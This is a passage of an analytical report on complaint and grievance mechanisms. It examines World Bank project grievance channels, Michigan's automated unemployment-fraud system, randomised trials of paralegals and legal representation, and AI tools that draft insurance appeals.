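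In Nepal the distrust built up over years. Landowners waited for payments whose timing nobody could explain, and officials offered 10% of market value for land under the cables that the authority was not buying. According to the Panel's 2016 summary, the slow payments and poor communication created mistrust that ended in violence. In April 2013 an indigenous peoples' group had warned of possible violence at the construction site, according to a case study of the line by the Coalition for Human Rights in Development. In 2022 the Panel recommended investigating a second Nepalese transmission line, again with grievance redress among the subjects (World Bank Inspection Panel, 2022).

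### Village authorities, tribal forums and hybrid committees

A channel that people already use removes most of these barriers because it is nearby and free, works in their language, and is run by someone they know. Several of Pfeil and Agarwal's interviewees argued for building on local institutions for these reasons. One said that people in their region did not use the "fancy" mechanisms of infrastructure projects and instead talked to someone they saw every other day.

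The Hubei Yiba highway in China is the best-documented example. Residents there took nearly all their grievances to the village authorities, even though the project had a text-message and web system that appeared to address every barrier in the manual. Workers, residents and farmers could complain from a mobile phone, with or without giving a name, and each message would reach the Bank, the highway agency and an independent monitor at the same time.

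The project's four-stage grievance procedure began with the village committee or the local resettlement office, where a person could complain in speech or in writing and was due an answer within two weeks. After that came the district office, the regional office and the civil court. Most villagers were therefore using the official first stage, but the record-keeping failed. Brown does not report how many of these complaints the village authorities settled, or how fairly.

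Pfeil and Agarwal describe an unnamed project with committees at four levels: village, union council (a group of villages), district and project. A few years in, staff noticed that many people were bypassing the committees and taking disputes to traditional tribal forums. People thought the forums were more forceful and effective, had no confidence in the community representatives on the committees, and saw no point in the union council and district levels.

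The plan for the Dasu dam in northern Pakistan has the same four levels, though that does not prove it is the same project. The dam was to displace 767 households in a district without land records, where tribal elders settle disputes in an assembly called a jirga. In its *Social and Resettlement Management Plan* (2014), WAPDA, the state authority building the dam, expected grievances from households that its survey had missed because they had migrated to higher ground. They would be in much the same position as the invented family that was away for the harvest.

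Six months after the date of that plan, *Unmet demands* (Sadaqat, 2014) reported that a jirga of elders from nine union councils had vowed to stop construction until the landowners got what they demanded. In May 2025, the authority's chairman went to a jirga of affected families, told them that the prime minister had formed a committee to hear their grievances, and asked them to call off a sit-in (*Dasu landowners end sit-in on Wapda chief's assurance*, Dawn, 2025). A jirga can get the head of the agency to come to it, which helps explain why people might prefer it to a committee.

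But a local forum may also be unfair. In an unnamed project described by Pfeil and Agarwal, tribal forums favoured a few male landlords and left many people, especially women, without a voice. Elsewhere, women did not feel able to bring land disputes to a committee of male elders because their community regarded land as "a man's business", although the constitution guaranteed them equality. A channel that runs through the village chief also doesn't help someone whose dispute is with the chief.

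A highway project in Kazakhstan shows what an outside channel can add. The planned local and national committees never formed, and most residents went to their local authorities as usual. The project's own mechanism received fewer than 200 complaints, although more than 35,000 people worked on the road directly or indirectly. Yet according to Brown, those complaints included reports of low pay and sexual harassment among the workforce, and the project leader valued the mechanism for catching such problems.

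Some projects have answered the objection with hybrid committees, which include both the traditional authority and the people it tends to leave out. At a dam project in Africa, an all-male group of elders had long presided over land sales and disputes. The project brought the elders into a grievance committee with women's representatives, members of other groups and a property lawyer who knew both national law and the area's complicated land rights. Pfeil and Agarwal report that this made it easier for women and younger people to come forward, and that the elders' presence gave the committee's decisions force. In the project with the tribal forums, staff changed the mechanism to take account of the forums and record their proceedings, and a female consultant began to receive women's complaints separately.

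Hybrid committees are a sensible response, but there is little evidence that they work. Pfeil and Agarwal give no numbers on who complained before and after the change, or on who won. Elders may not listen to two women added to their committee. The Bank's projects could count complaints by women and record the outcomes, which would help show whether hybrid committees work.

### Grievances that are requests for information

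Many entries in grievance registers are questions. According to Pfeil and Agarwal, people often file a "grievance" because they do not understand what the project is for or, if it resettles people, what compensation they are entitled to. The project has usually failed to tell them, and the grievance desk is the only place they can ask.

This matters for access because a person needs to know the rule before she can tell whether someone has broken it. If the road agency had published its payment rates, a farmer could write that he had received less than the policy entitled him to. Without the rates he can only ask why his payment is so small, and an officer can close the entry by telling him that it is the amount on the list. Pfeil and Agarwal suggest giving people better information at the start, which would reduce entries and let staff deal with the serious ones sooner. Registers that mix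 questions with complaints also make a mechanism look busier and more successful than it is, because a question is much easier to close than a dispute.

Still, staff should hesitate before excluding questions from the register. "Why is our name not on the list?" is a request for information, but the family from the road project would also begin a complaint about several years' income by asking it.

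### Michigan's unemployment fraud system, 2013 to 2015

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment claims. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records. Where the two disagreed, it could accuse the claimant, decide the case and set the penalty without an employee looking at the file. One of its methods was to spread a person's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks in it, so someone who had earned all of that pay before losing a job could appear to have been working while on benefit.

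The agency accused claimants of fraud by placing a questionnaire in their online accounts, which they had ten days to answer. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the claimants alleged that the agency sent no letter or email to tell them the questionnaire was there, and the federal appeals court had to take their allegations as true at that stage of the case. Many claimants had stopped collecting benefits and had no reason to log in. If they did not answer in time, the system recorded fraud.

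A formal notice followed, and the claimant had 30 days to appeal. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state collected it by taking wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned that the state had accused them of fraud when their refund did not arrive, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

The agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. It then reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% of them did not involve fraud. In a fuller review, completed in 2017 after it settled a federal lawsuit, the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% of another 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. That makes about 44,000 wrong findings, and the agency refunded some $21 million. Because the review was not limited to people who had appealed, these shares measure the errors much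 more directly than a reversal rate on appeal does. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid.

Michigan later changed its law so that an agency employee must examine the facts before the agency finds fraud. Some of the accused sued the state for damages, but a lower court dismissed the case as filed too late because it counted the time limit from the agency's notices. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), the Michigan Supreme Court counted instead from the day the state took the money, so two of the three named plaintiffs could proceed with their claims. In 2022 it held that people could seek damages for violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. That October, the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million.

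The most harmful barrier was that people did not know what was happening. The sums at stake could reach five times the disputed benefit before interest, so travel costs or a low opinion of the agency would not have stopped many people who did know. Short deadlines made the problem worse, since a person who logged in after two weeks had already missed the first chance to answer. The questionnaire also created a kind of language barrier, because it asked claimants, in effect, whether they had deliberately lied, without laying out the evidence against them. Distance was not a barrier, as anyone with an internet connection could log in. The main accounts of the case do not mention fear of retaliation.

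Like the text-message system in Hubei, the online account was a convenient channel that officials had chosen and the people concerned did not use. Villagers in Hubei could go to the village committee instead, and nothing happened to them if they never sent a text, but the agency in Michigan treated a failure to respond as an admission of guilt. Some laws now require agencies to tell people when a computer has made a decision about them, but in Michigan that notice would have gone to the same unopened accounts.

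## Help from a paralegal or other advocate

People who know about a complaint channel and can reach it may still not know what to write, or may give up after repeated visits without an answer. An advocate takes their side and helps them pursue the complaint. Advocates include community paralegals, lawyers, union officials, social workers and neighbours who have been through the same procedure. Most of the evidence on advocates is favourable, but few studies compare people who had help with similar people who did not.

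### What an advocate adds

Suppose the kitchen worker takes the letter refusing her rent claim to a paralegal. He tells her that she has thirty days to appeal and that the agency's own rules treat back pay as income for the months in which she earned it. Then he gets her employer to write a letter stating when she earned the back pay, and he drafts an appeal that answers the reason for the refusal. Two weeks later she has heard nothing, so he rings the agency and finds out which officer has the file. Many complaints need more follow-up than someone working shifts can manage.

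The paralegal's other two contributions depend on who he is. He may have standing with officials who have dealt with him for years and know that his cases are usually sound, so a caseworker who would leave the kitchen worker waiting at the counter takes his call. He can also threaten to take the case to a senior manager, a newspaper or a court, but officials have to believe that he, or a lawyer backing him, would do it.

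An advocate's information and help with paperwork make it easier for people to file a complaint, which was the weakest stage in the hypothetical agency's figures. Once staff have registered the complaint, it has to reach someone with the power to change the decision, and the advocate's follow-up, standing and threat to escalate matter more. A good leaflet could replace some of the information, but not the follow-up.

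Community paralegals also mediate between private parties. If two brothers claim the same field, or a man stops supporting his child, the paralegal may look for terms both sides can accept. A mediator takes neither side, and the parties can end the dispute by agreeing. The family missing from the road agency's compensation list cannot settle with the surveyor, who has no power to pay them. They need an official to reopen the list. A paralegal who is good at calming quarrels may have no influence at the ministry, so success at mediation is weak evidence of success with complaints against an agency.

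### The randomised trial in Liberia

The best experimental evidence on community paralegals comes from Liberia, and most of it concerns mediation. *Law Without Lawyers* (Sandefur, Siddiqi and Varvaloucas, 2012), a policy brief, describes Liberia and Sierra Leone as recovering from war, with justice systems that people often associate with corruption and most people living far from lawyers. To test whether paralegals helped, Sandefur and Siddiqi ran a randomised trial in Liberia with people who had brought their problems to paralegals.

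The researchers interviewed 420 clients at the start. Half of them, chosen at random, got a paralegal's help at once, and the other half waited three months and served as the comparison group. The researchers re-interviewed 398 of the clients (95%), so dropouts are unlikely to have distorted the results much.

Clients who got help immediately were more satisfied with how their cases had gone. The share who had paid a bribe was 10 percentage points lower, or about 20 fewer people in a group of about 200. Their households also reported more reliable access to enough food. That is plausible if paralegals helped clients recover debts or get support for their children, since poor families spend much of any extra money on food.

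Because the draw was random, the two groups should have differed only in when they got help. But most of the cases were private disputes that the paralegals mediated, so the trial did not test whether paralegals can get an agency to change a decision. Bribes may have fallen because officials behaved better towards people who had a paralegal with them, or because clients who settled through mediation had fewer dealings with the officials who ask for bribes.

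The outcomes are also self-reported, and clients who have just had free, friendly help may rate the result too generously. Three months is also a short time, because neighbours who agree on a boundary in March can fall out again at the next planting. Some of the waiting clients may have put their disputes on hold because they knew help was coming. They would then have looked worse off than people with no prospect of a paralegal, and the trial would have overstated the benefit.

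### Programmes that take complaints to the state

Sandefur and colleagues also note that the authorities hold some people for long periods without trial. Mediators cannot settle this problem, because only the state can release these people or bring them to court. Many studies examine paralegals and other advocates who press the state to act, but nearly all provide weaker evidence than the Liberian trial.

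One review gathered 199 studies of legal empowerment, which means efforts to help people understand and use the law. Nearly 40% covered Asia and more than a third covered Africa. The most commonly reported benefits were greater legal knowledge and greater willingness to act on it. Nearly 90 studies reported changes in law, policy or official practice, ranging from a local office doing its job properly to a new national rule.

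That figure is not a success rate. The reviewers accepted each study's conclusions without grading its methods, and the most common sources of data were case studies and interviews. They recorded no effect only where researchers had looked for an effect and found none. They also warned that good results are more likely to be published, and they worked for an organisation that supports paralegals.

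The reviewers were also cautious about comparing methods. Studies reported some institutional change in 53 programmes that used advocacy, 13 that used legal aid and 12 that used laws on access to official information. Advocacy may work better, but people who study campaigns may also be more likely to ask whether an institution changed.

Maru and Gauri's comparison of paralegals in South Africa, the Philippines, Indonesia, Kenya, Sierra Leone and Liberia follows cases in more depth. Its chapter on Sierra Leone is *Squeezing Justice Out of a Broken System* (2018), and its chapter on Liberia, *The Contributions of Community-Based Paralegals in Delivering Access to Justice* (2018), covers the programme that Sandefur and Siddiqi tested. Case studies are good for showing how a result came about, as with the petition that closed the sand mine in Mbiuni, but they can't show how many similar petitions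 failed in towns that no researcher visited.

Namati's health advocates in Mozambique teach people what national health policy entitles them to, help patients complain, and bring communities and clinic staff together to solve problems. Ellie Feinglass, Nadja Gomes and Vivek Maru reported in 2016 that 21 advocates and their clients had won redress for more than a thousand grievances at 27 health facilities in three years, or about a dozen a year at each facility. A single case can help many people, since a clinic that restocks a medicine for one patient has it for others too.

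Feinglass and her co-authors also argued that organisations should not train advocates and then leave them to work alone. Advocates did best in a team that supervised them and could take hard cases to higher authorities, which gave them an organised way to threaten escalation. The team also used its case records to press for changes in national policy, as Kenyan paralegals did in their campaign over identity cards. However, the thousand grievances come from the programme's own records, and there was no comparison with clinics without an advocate. Managers would probably have fixed some of the problems anyway.

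### Alaska's community justice workers

The same difficulty arises in a rich country. In 2022 the Alaska Supreme Court allowed people without law licences to give legal advice and representation in certain kinds of case after training with the Alaska Legal Services Corporation, a legal aid organisation. The trainees may be health workers, tribal employees, shelter staff or retired volunteers. More than 200 have completed at least one of the online courses, which cover federal food aid, wills, child welfare cases involving Native families, partner violence and consumer debt.

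Alaska's community justice workers mostly handle food-aid cases. *Analysis of the Social and Economic Impact of the Alaska Community Justice Worker Program* (Burnett, Sandefur and Teufel, 2025) examines the organisation's case records from December 2021 to March 2025. The workers handled more than 1,400 food-aid cases in that period, and the records show that the client received the benefit in 73% of them. The other 27% may include people who received food aid without the organisation hearing of it, as well as people who never got it.

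Burnett and colleagues value the food aid at $23.6 million for about 850 households, or some $28,000 each, so the figure must cover many months of benefits. They also estimate a return of about $25 for every dollar spent under one federal grant. Both figures depend on what would have happened without the justice workers, and there was no comparison group to measure that. The help was worth one month's food to a family that would otherwise have received the same aid a month later, and the full amount to a family that would have given up.

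The brief is better evidence of how far the help reached. Between 2022 and 2024 the yearly number of cases rose nearly seventeenfold. Most of the justice workers' clients lived outside Alaska's three largest urban areas, and 60% were Alaska Native or American Indian. Some lived in villages with no lawyer and no road out, where they might otherwise have had no help. The legal aid organisation that runs the programme also paid for the research.

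### Offers of representation in Massachusetts unemployment appeals

A randomised trial in Boston did have a comparison group, and it provides the strongest evidence against assuming that advocates win cases. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, worked with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by law students under the supervision of experienced lawyers. The students represented people in appeals over unemployment benefits. More people asked for help than the students could take on.

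The researchers used the shortage to run an experiment. Callers who agreed to take part entered a random draw. The students offered to represent those selected and gave everyone else the phone numbers of other legal aid providers. Between the summer of 2008 and the spring of 2010, 207 cases entered the study, and the state's unemployment agency later supplied the results.

In Massachusetts a claims adjuster makes the first decision on a claim, and either the worker or the former employer can appeal. The appeal is a short trial in which an administrative law judge hears the case afresh and can reverse the adjuster. In about 38% of the cases in the study, the agency had first granted the benefit and the employer was appealing.

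| | Offered the students' help | Not offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Worker won the appeal | 76% | 72% |
| Worker won, where the agency had first refused the claim | 70% | 65% |
| Average days from first interview to decision | 53 | 37 |
| Average days, where the agency had first refused the claim | 46 | 38 |
| Worker had a representative, from any source | over 90% | about 39% |

The difference of about five points in the win rate could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of an offer runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16, or from a loss of 6 to a gain of 9 after the researchers adjusted for the workers' circumstances. They could therefore rule out a large benefit with some confidence, but not a small one. A trial would need around 1,200 people in each group to reliably detect a true gain of five points.

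The effect on delay was much clearer. An offer of representation lengthened the time to a decision by about 40%, with an interval of 20% to 70%. Representatives ask judges to postpone hearings because they need time to collect evidence and prepare. Workers the agency wrongly refused have no benefit to live on in the meantime, although they receive back payments if they win. For workers who would have won anyway, the offer probably meant waiting longer for the money, but this is an inference because the researchers measured the date of the decision, not the date of payment.

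One explanation they considered for the small effect on wins is that people who find and call a student law office are unusually capable or have unusually strong cases. Workers who were not offered help won 65% of the appeals they brought themselves, compared with 47% for Massachusetts as a whole. The statewide figure includes other offices and other kinds of dispute, but the gap is wide enough to make the explanation plausible.

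Another is that the claims adjuster and the judge already did much of an advocate's work. The adjuster had contacted both sides and gathered the documents before the hearing. At the hearings the researchers watched, the judge explained the issues, asked the first questions and let each side tell its story, with relaxed rules of evidence. The legal questions may also have been fairly simple, since most cases depended on why the worker had left the job.

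Greiner and Pattanayak rejected the idea that the students were poor lawyers. They had watched the students work, and one of the state's hearing officers told them that the students knew their cases. Greiner had a stake in the question because he was on Harvard's law faculty, but the selection process and supervision they describe support their judgement.

The researchers also gave little weight to the objection that too many people in the comparison group had found help elsewhere, because the difference between the groups was large enough to reveal the delay. The objection deserves a little more weight for wins, since the offer raised the share of workers with a representative by only about 51 percentage points. If the offer affected wins only through representation, dividing the five-point difference in wins by 0.51 gives a gain of about nine points in the chance of winning for workers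 who had a representative because of the offer. The researchers' interval for that effect ran from −14 to +23 points, which they called useless.

The trial also gives reason to be cautious about the other evidence. People who find an advocate tend to be more persistent than people who don't, and persistence helps win cases. Researchers who simply compare the two groups may therefore credit the advocate with what the client would have achieved alone. Greiner and Pattanayak reviewed dozens of US studies of legal representation and judged only two, both randomised, to be clearly trustworthy. One of those, in New York's housing court, found that lawyers made a large difference for poor tenants. Representation in court may therefore matter a great deal in some procedures and little in others.

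Every worker in the Massachusetts trial already had an appeal under way and had sought help, so the trial began after the stage at which most complaints are lost. If advocates at the invented benefits agency raised the rate at the last stage, correction, from 80% to 85%, corrections would rise from 43 to 46. If they instead doubled the share of people who file, corrections would reach 86, provided officials could handle the extra cases. No randomised trial has measured how advocates affect whether wrongly refused people file.

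### Land deeds near Chennai and housing near Boston

Interviews with people who contest official decisions suggest what advocates do when the procedure gives less help. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024), Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues interviewed 44 people in 2023, in a largely rural area near Chennai in southern India and in two cities near Boston. They spoke to applicants, the caseworkers and lawyers who helped them, and officials.

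The applicants near Chennai were Irula, an indigenous community with little land. They wanted a patta, a free deed to a plot, which a family needs to build there under the government's housing scheme. Applications took years. Officials often asked for a bribe to acknowledge an application, and sometimes later claimed they had never received the application.

Two coordinators from a local organisation, both Irula themselves, had found a way to prevent this. They told families to copy every application before handing it in and made sure it showed the submission date. At each follow-up meeting, they asked the official to sign and date the family's copy. An official who had signed could no longer plausibly say the application had never arrived. If he still did nothing, the coordinators could file a request under India's Right to Information Act to find out where in the office the application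 was.

They also took applications to officials' superiors. On Mondays the district collector, who heads the district administration, receives petitions with the officers for each area present. Karusala and colleagues watched a coordinator hand an application to the collector, who called the responsible officer forward and asked him to deal with it. The trip took 45 minutes by bus, but it meant the order came from the officer's superior.

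Many of the women were afraid to approach officials alone, and residents of one village said a local leader had held back their housing because they had not supported him in an election. Families therefore wrote letters together. One group of women, whose husbands were missing, could not get widows' benefits because they had no death certificates. They and others staged a sit-in at the collector's office, reporters took an interest, and the women got their cards. The organisation's lawyer kept court action as a fallback. In one village, the coordinators had asked for a water connection without success, but the local leader provided it as soon as the lawyer stepped in. The lawyer attributed this to the threat of a petition to the court or the collector.

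Near Boston, the problem was more often a missed message than a lost application. People waited years for public housing or a voucher towards private rent, but generally had ten days to answer a letter from the local housing authority. One woman followed up on her application for about a decade before learning that her name was no longer on the list, and the staff told her to apply again. A caseworker said the authority was more flexible about deadlines when a lawyer wrote to explain why the client had missed one.

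Lawyers also helped people put their cases in terms the authority would accept. US law requires housing authorities to adjust their rules for disabled tenants, an adjustment called a "reasonable accommodation". According to one lawyer, officials are not supposed to insist on that phrase, yet people who did not use it often got no help. Another lawyer coached clients facing the loss of their housing to answer briefly, stay calm and bring evidence that addressed the reason given in the letter. A tenant might only apologise for a problem, while a lawyer would explain that the tenant was in treatment for depression and that her doctor would review her medication.

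One applicant, an immigrant from El Salvador, appealed after the authority refused her priority for housing. She relied on her case manager, who understood the refusal and took her through the appeal, and she won. When asked afterwards why she had been refused, she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." She also said she wouldn't appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to bother anyone.

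The study was small and the researchers reached people mainly through advocates, so those who had contested a decision alone, or had given up, were less likely to be included. Near Chennai, one of the organisation's workers translated the Tamil conversations, which may have discouraged criticism of the organisation. Karusala and colleagues do not count wins or compare outcomes with and without help, so their evidence is about what advocates do and why people think they need them.

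It does help explain the Massachusetts trial, though. In the unemployment hearings a judge asked the questions that brought out the relevant facts, while in the housing appeals, by the lawyers' account, applicants had to know which facts mattered and how to present them. An advocate can add more when applicants have to do this themselves, and probably still more in an office where officials deny having received the form. An agency could reduce the need for advocates by giving people a signed copy, a named contact and a reviewer who asks questions.

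### What the interviews imply for automated decisions

The land offices near Chennai and the housing authorities near Boston made these decisions without algorithms. Karusala and colleagues chose them because governments are developing algorithmic tools for housing and other public services. The researchers acknowledge that introducing an algorithm could itself change how people behave and contest decisions.

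Karusala and colleagues' main conclusion is that an explanation is not enough. Tools for recourse list changes that a person could make before applying again, but the applicants in the study needed to know how to argue against a refusal, for instance by showing that they were an exception or that the agency had missed something about their situation. The researchers suggest that a refusal could come with a list of common defences, and that the system could ask applicants whether they want an advocate to contact them. In borderline cases, the program could ask for more information before refusing, much as one housing authority writes to applicants before rejecting them because of a criminal record.

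They also warn that a detailed explanation might make a decision harder to contest, because a caseworker faced with three pages of computer-generated reasons may be less willing to listen to a client who disputes them. They therefore want agencies to tell reviewers whether to consider the program's output when someone is contesting it. The study did not test these proposals.

One of the Boston lawyers was contesting a privately owned algorithm, a tenant-screening program that landlords used and that turned people down without an obvious reason. To find plaintiffs, the lawyer worked with housing organisations that were already in touch with people the program had rejected and could help them deal with the refusal. The lawyer's team could then test which kinds of application the program accepted and whether the landlords and the screening company responded to appeals.

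*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work on a larger scale, drawing on 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build or use AI systems. Public-interest groups brought related complaints together, filed class actions, approached regulators and ran media campaigns. Their help mattered most where the harm was spread across many people and hard for any one of them to prove.

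Pi and colleagues list the strength of the coalition and the publicity it attracts among the factors that affected a campaign's outcome. They found that institutions often delayed or made partial concessions, and advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after winning until the promised change takes effect. This is also a form of follow-up, but on behalf of a group. The researchers searched news reports, academic work and a database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "lawsuit", and chose well-documented cases, which would leave out people who gave up quietly.

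### AI tools that draft appeals

Software now gives people with complaints some of the help an advocate would, and companies have promoted it most in US health insurance. Claimable charges $50 for an appeal letter that combines medical and legal arguments. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, published in April 2026, Claimable covered 28 conditions and 90 treatments and reported that about three in four users got their refusal reversed. Counterforce Health, a non-profit, writes letters for free, based on the patient's policy and on appeals that have succeeded. It sends copies to state insurance regulators so that they can spot patterns in the refusals.

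A 75% success rate is lower than the 80.7% of Medicare Advantage appeals that succeeded in 2024 and the nearly 82% that Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites from another study. But it is much higher than the 34% for HealthCare.gov plans.

Neither comparison is fair, because the company chooses which treatments to cover, and its customers choose to pay and may have any kind of insurance. The 75% is also the company's own figure. To find out whether the letters help, researchers would need to copy the Massachusetts design, offer the tool to a random half of the people with a recent refusal, and compare the two halves, including everyone who never appealed.

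Researchers have begun to test appeal letters written by language models. In *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026) had four models write appeals for a simulated patient whose insurer had refused a radiology procedure, to see whether the letters were accurate, clinically valid and usable. One of the models was Claude 3.5, from 2024, and today's models write considerably better. But a good letter is only useful if someone at the insurer reads it and can change the decision, which a simulated case cannot test.

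The tools may do more good by getting people to appeal than by improving their arguments. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* attributes uncorrected refusals partly to confusing letters from insurers, which discourage people from appealing. If easier drafting led to appeals against another 5% of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, and only 40% of those appeals succeeded, half the current rate, insurers would still reverse about 82,000 more refusals a year. This assumes that insurers would review the extra appeals as carefully as they do now.

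That may not happen. WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* reports criticism from the law professor Jennifer Oliva, who expects an arms race in which insurers respond to patients' software with more AI of their own. Claimable's side replied that insurers already used AI against patients, so leaving patients without tools would hardly be fairer. A letter provides only information and paperwork. If the insurer ignores it, the patient still has to make the phone calls, although Counterforce's copies to the regulator at least inform someone with power over the insurer of the refusal.

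## Power to change the decision

A paralegal who rings the benefits agency every week can speed up a complaint only if somebody there can act on it. At the invented agency, half of the registered complaints never reached such a person. An officer needs four things to have power over a decision: the legal authority to change it, the money to pay for the correction, enough time or staff to investigate the case, and the information that would show whether the decision was wrong. An officer at the road agency may be certain that the surveyors missed a family and still have to turn the family away because the compensation budget ran out in March.

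A duty to reply is much easier for her to meet, since a refusal sent on time satisfies it. Receipts, case numbers and deadlines are part of this duty. They are useful because a written refusal gives the family something to appeal against, but an officer can comply with all of them without having the power to add a name to the list.

Officials can also have less authority than a project's documents indicate. Pfeil and Agarwal explain that a resettlement plan for a World Bank project may entitle people without land titles to compensation, or set higher rates than national law allows. Local officials know the national law well but are barely familiar with the loan agreement. Some doubt that the plan is legally valid, and some fear an audit or suspicion of corruption if they pay more than the law provides. An honest official may therefore refuse a claim that the plan would allow.

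### Voice and teeth

Researchers who study how citizens hold governments to account often write of "voice", meaning what people say to the state, and "teeth". Fox (2015), in *Social Accountability*, defines teeth as the state's capacity to respond to voice, which includes punishing officials but also removing the cause of a complaint. Fox draws mainly on 25 quantitative evaluations of programmes that gave people information about public services or a part in overseeing them. The argument runs as follows:

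1. People with little power weigh the cost of speaking up against the chance that it will change anything. Learning that a service is bad does not make speaking safer or more likely to work.
2. When people do complain, a local official can usually ignore them, because the causes of the trouble often lie further up.
3. Complaints therefore change things only if someone inside the state is both willing and able to act on them.
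4. Voice and teeth strengthen each other. A response encourages more people to complain, and public pressure helps officials who want reform to overcome colleagues who don't.

It follows that a programme which only informs people and invites them to speak will usually disappoint.

An experiment in Uttar Pradesh, India, supports the claim that information is not enough. Researchers and an education charity held village meetings about how little children were learning and about the committees through which parents could press for better schools. They found that 92% of villagers did not know the committees existed. Parents came to the meetings, and some families accepted training to teach reading outside school, but none of the measures made parents more involved with the state schools. Local officials chose the parents on these committees, so a few more parents speaking up would probably have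 achieved little.

Fox uses a road-building experiment in Indonesia to show that pressure from above and from below can work together. Government audits cut the share of missing money from 24% to 16%, while villagers' own monitoring did little. The audits rarely led to official penalties, and local officials seem mainly to have feared how villagers would react to the results. Many readers nonetheless concluded that only the auditors had made a difference.

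The argument has weaknesses. Fox already knew the results when sorting programmes into those that relied on voice alone and those that combined it with reform of the state, and a helpful reform is easier to spot behind a success than behind a failure. Fox concedes that the cases do not prove a general rule. One success also fits the argument poorly. In Uganda, community meetings and local agreements with health workers cut infant deaths by a third, and the workers' main incentives appear to have been social, such as approval or criticism from residents, rather than discipline from above. The definition of teeth is also nearly circular, since an agency that responds must have had the capacity to respond. An assessor can avoid this problem by checking for authority, money, staff and information before anyone has complained.

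### A governor in Fez and a regulation in South Asia

The Artisan and Fez Medina Project in Morocco had to relocate traditional artisans. An artisan who moves a workshop may need a water connection, electricity, a permit and some money, and no single agency provides them all. Pfeil and Agarwal report that the regional governor, the highest political figure in the region, led the effort to set up the grievance committee and attended its regular meetings. As a result, the water and power utilities, the city authority, and both official and unofficial artisans' associations came too. They agreed on compensation and assistance at the meetings and then provided it.

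The governor's presence gave the committee authority it would otherwise have lacked, much as the district collector's petition day near Chennai put an officer's superior in the room. Pfeil and Agarwal give no figures on how many artisans complained or what they received. They also note that getting someone so senior to attend is easier when a project matters to the government and outsiders are watching it. A governor is unlikely to attend grievance hearings for every rural road project.

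In an urban development project in South Asia, a regulation gave land acquisition and resettlement committees the power to raise a complainant's compensation according to set criteria. National legislation did not cover people who lost income without losing land, which fell short of the Bank's requirements. The government and the Bank therefore drew up the regulation together, and the cabinet approved it. Committee members could cite it if an auditor questioned a higher payment.

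One of the Bank specialists whom Pfeil and Agarwal interviewed judged that this mechanism appeared to work much better than others without legal backing. This is one opinion from the Bank's side, and nobody can check it against payment records because the project is unnamed. It is still plausible, because the regulation allowed payments by officials who had been afraid or unable to make them.

### Money and staff

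Authority to award compensation is of little use without money to pay it. Resettlement budgets typically cover the cost of running a grievance mechanism but rarely include a reserve for paying people whose complaints turn out to be valid. One interviewee had seen a few projects with no such provision and compared them to "inviting a thousand people to a party without preparing the food".

Projects often have no budget even for running their grievance mechanisms. In the World Bank's 2020 survey, 41% of projects had no such budget and 38% had no coordinator. A 2016 review of Bank projects in the Western Balkans, which Pfeil and Agarwal cite, found that only 22% had an earmarked budget. Village committee members are usually unpaid volunteers. Some mechanisms lack stationery or a vehicle to visit disputed fields, and their cases pile up or stay half finished. The survey percentages concern the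 cost of handling complaints, and a project with a coordinator and a phone line could still be unable to pay a justified claim.

The Pantawid cash-transfer programme in the Philippines is the usual counter-example. Pfeil and Agarwal credit it with more than 200 dedicated grievance staff and over half a million resolved complaints. Melad (2023), in *From Complaints to Opportunities*, analysed the programme's records of about 1.2 million complaints from 2014 to 2022. Staff resolved half of them within 12 days and about 72% within the official time limit. The programme could also pay overdue grants, and these payments had reached $71 million, according to a 2014 World Bank case study that Melad summarises.

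The results depended on what the complaint was about:

| Complaint | Time limit (calendar days) | Half resolved within | Three quarters resolved within | Share resolved on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing payment | 120 days | 16 days | 62 days | 85% |
| Problem with a cash card | 39 days | 8 days | 26 days | 82% |
| Appeal for reinstatement | 49 days | 14 days | 43 days | 75% |
| Request to join the programme | 9 days | 33 days | 66 days | 32% |

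Requests to join did badly partly because their time limit was so short. Three quarters of them were settled within about nine weeks, much the same as for payments. But programme staff can correct a payment, while a separate office decides which households count as poor, so staff may mark a request to join as "resolved" once they have referred the family to that office. According to the 2014 case study, a wrongly excluded family might have to wait for the next national household survey, which takes place about every five years.

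Requests to join and appeals for reinstatement together fell from about 40% of complaints in 2014 to about 1% in 2016. Melad thinks this was probably because new registrations were frozen that year and the list of eligible households had run out. There were still poor families outside the programme, but staff could no longer admit them, and their complaints almost disappeared from the statistics.

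In 2022 the programme had 278 grievance staff, including IT administrators, or one for every 577 complaints. Over 250 working days a year, that is two or three complaints a day for each of them. In one region, where about 50,000 people asked for a new assessment, each staff member had 3,372 cases, or more than 13 a day. With six hours a day for casework, a staff member could spend about two and a half hours on each complaint at the average load, but under half an hour in that region. Melad had no staffing data for the statistical analysis of delays, so the study cannot show how much extra staff would have sped up the system.

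Grievance mechanisms also depend on information. When the programme's complaints database failed in 2016, recorded complaints fell to about 68,000, from 107,000 the year before. Beneficiaries and frontline staff interviewed in 2019 and 2020 rarely knew what had happened to a complaint unless they asked the regional office. Some requests to change the family member who collects the grant took six months to two years.

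### Escalation

Escalation means passing a complaint to a higher level because the lower one has not settled it. If complainants have to request escalation, those who need it most may give up. Automatic escalation moves the case up when a deadline passes. Pfeil and Agarwal argue that officials are more likely to deal with a complaint when they know that doing nothing will send it to their superiors.

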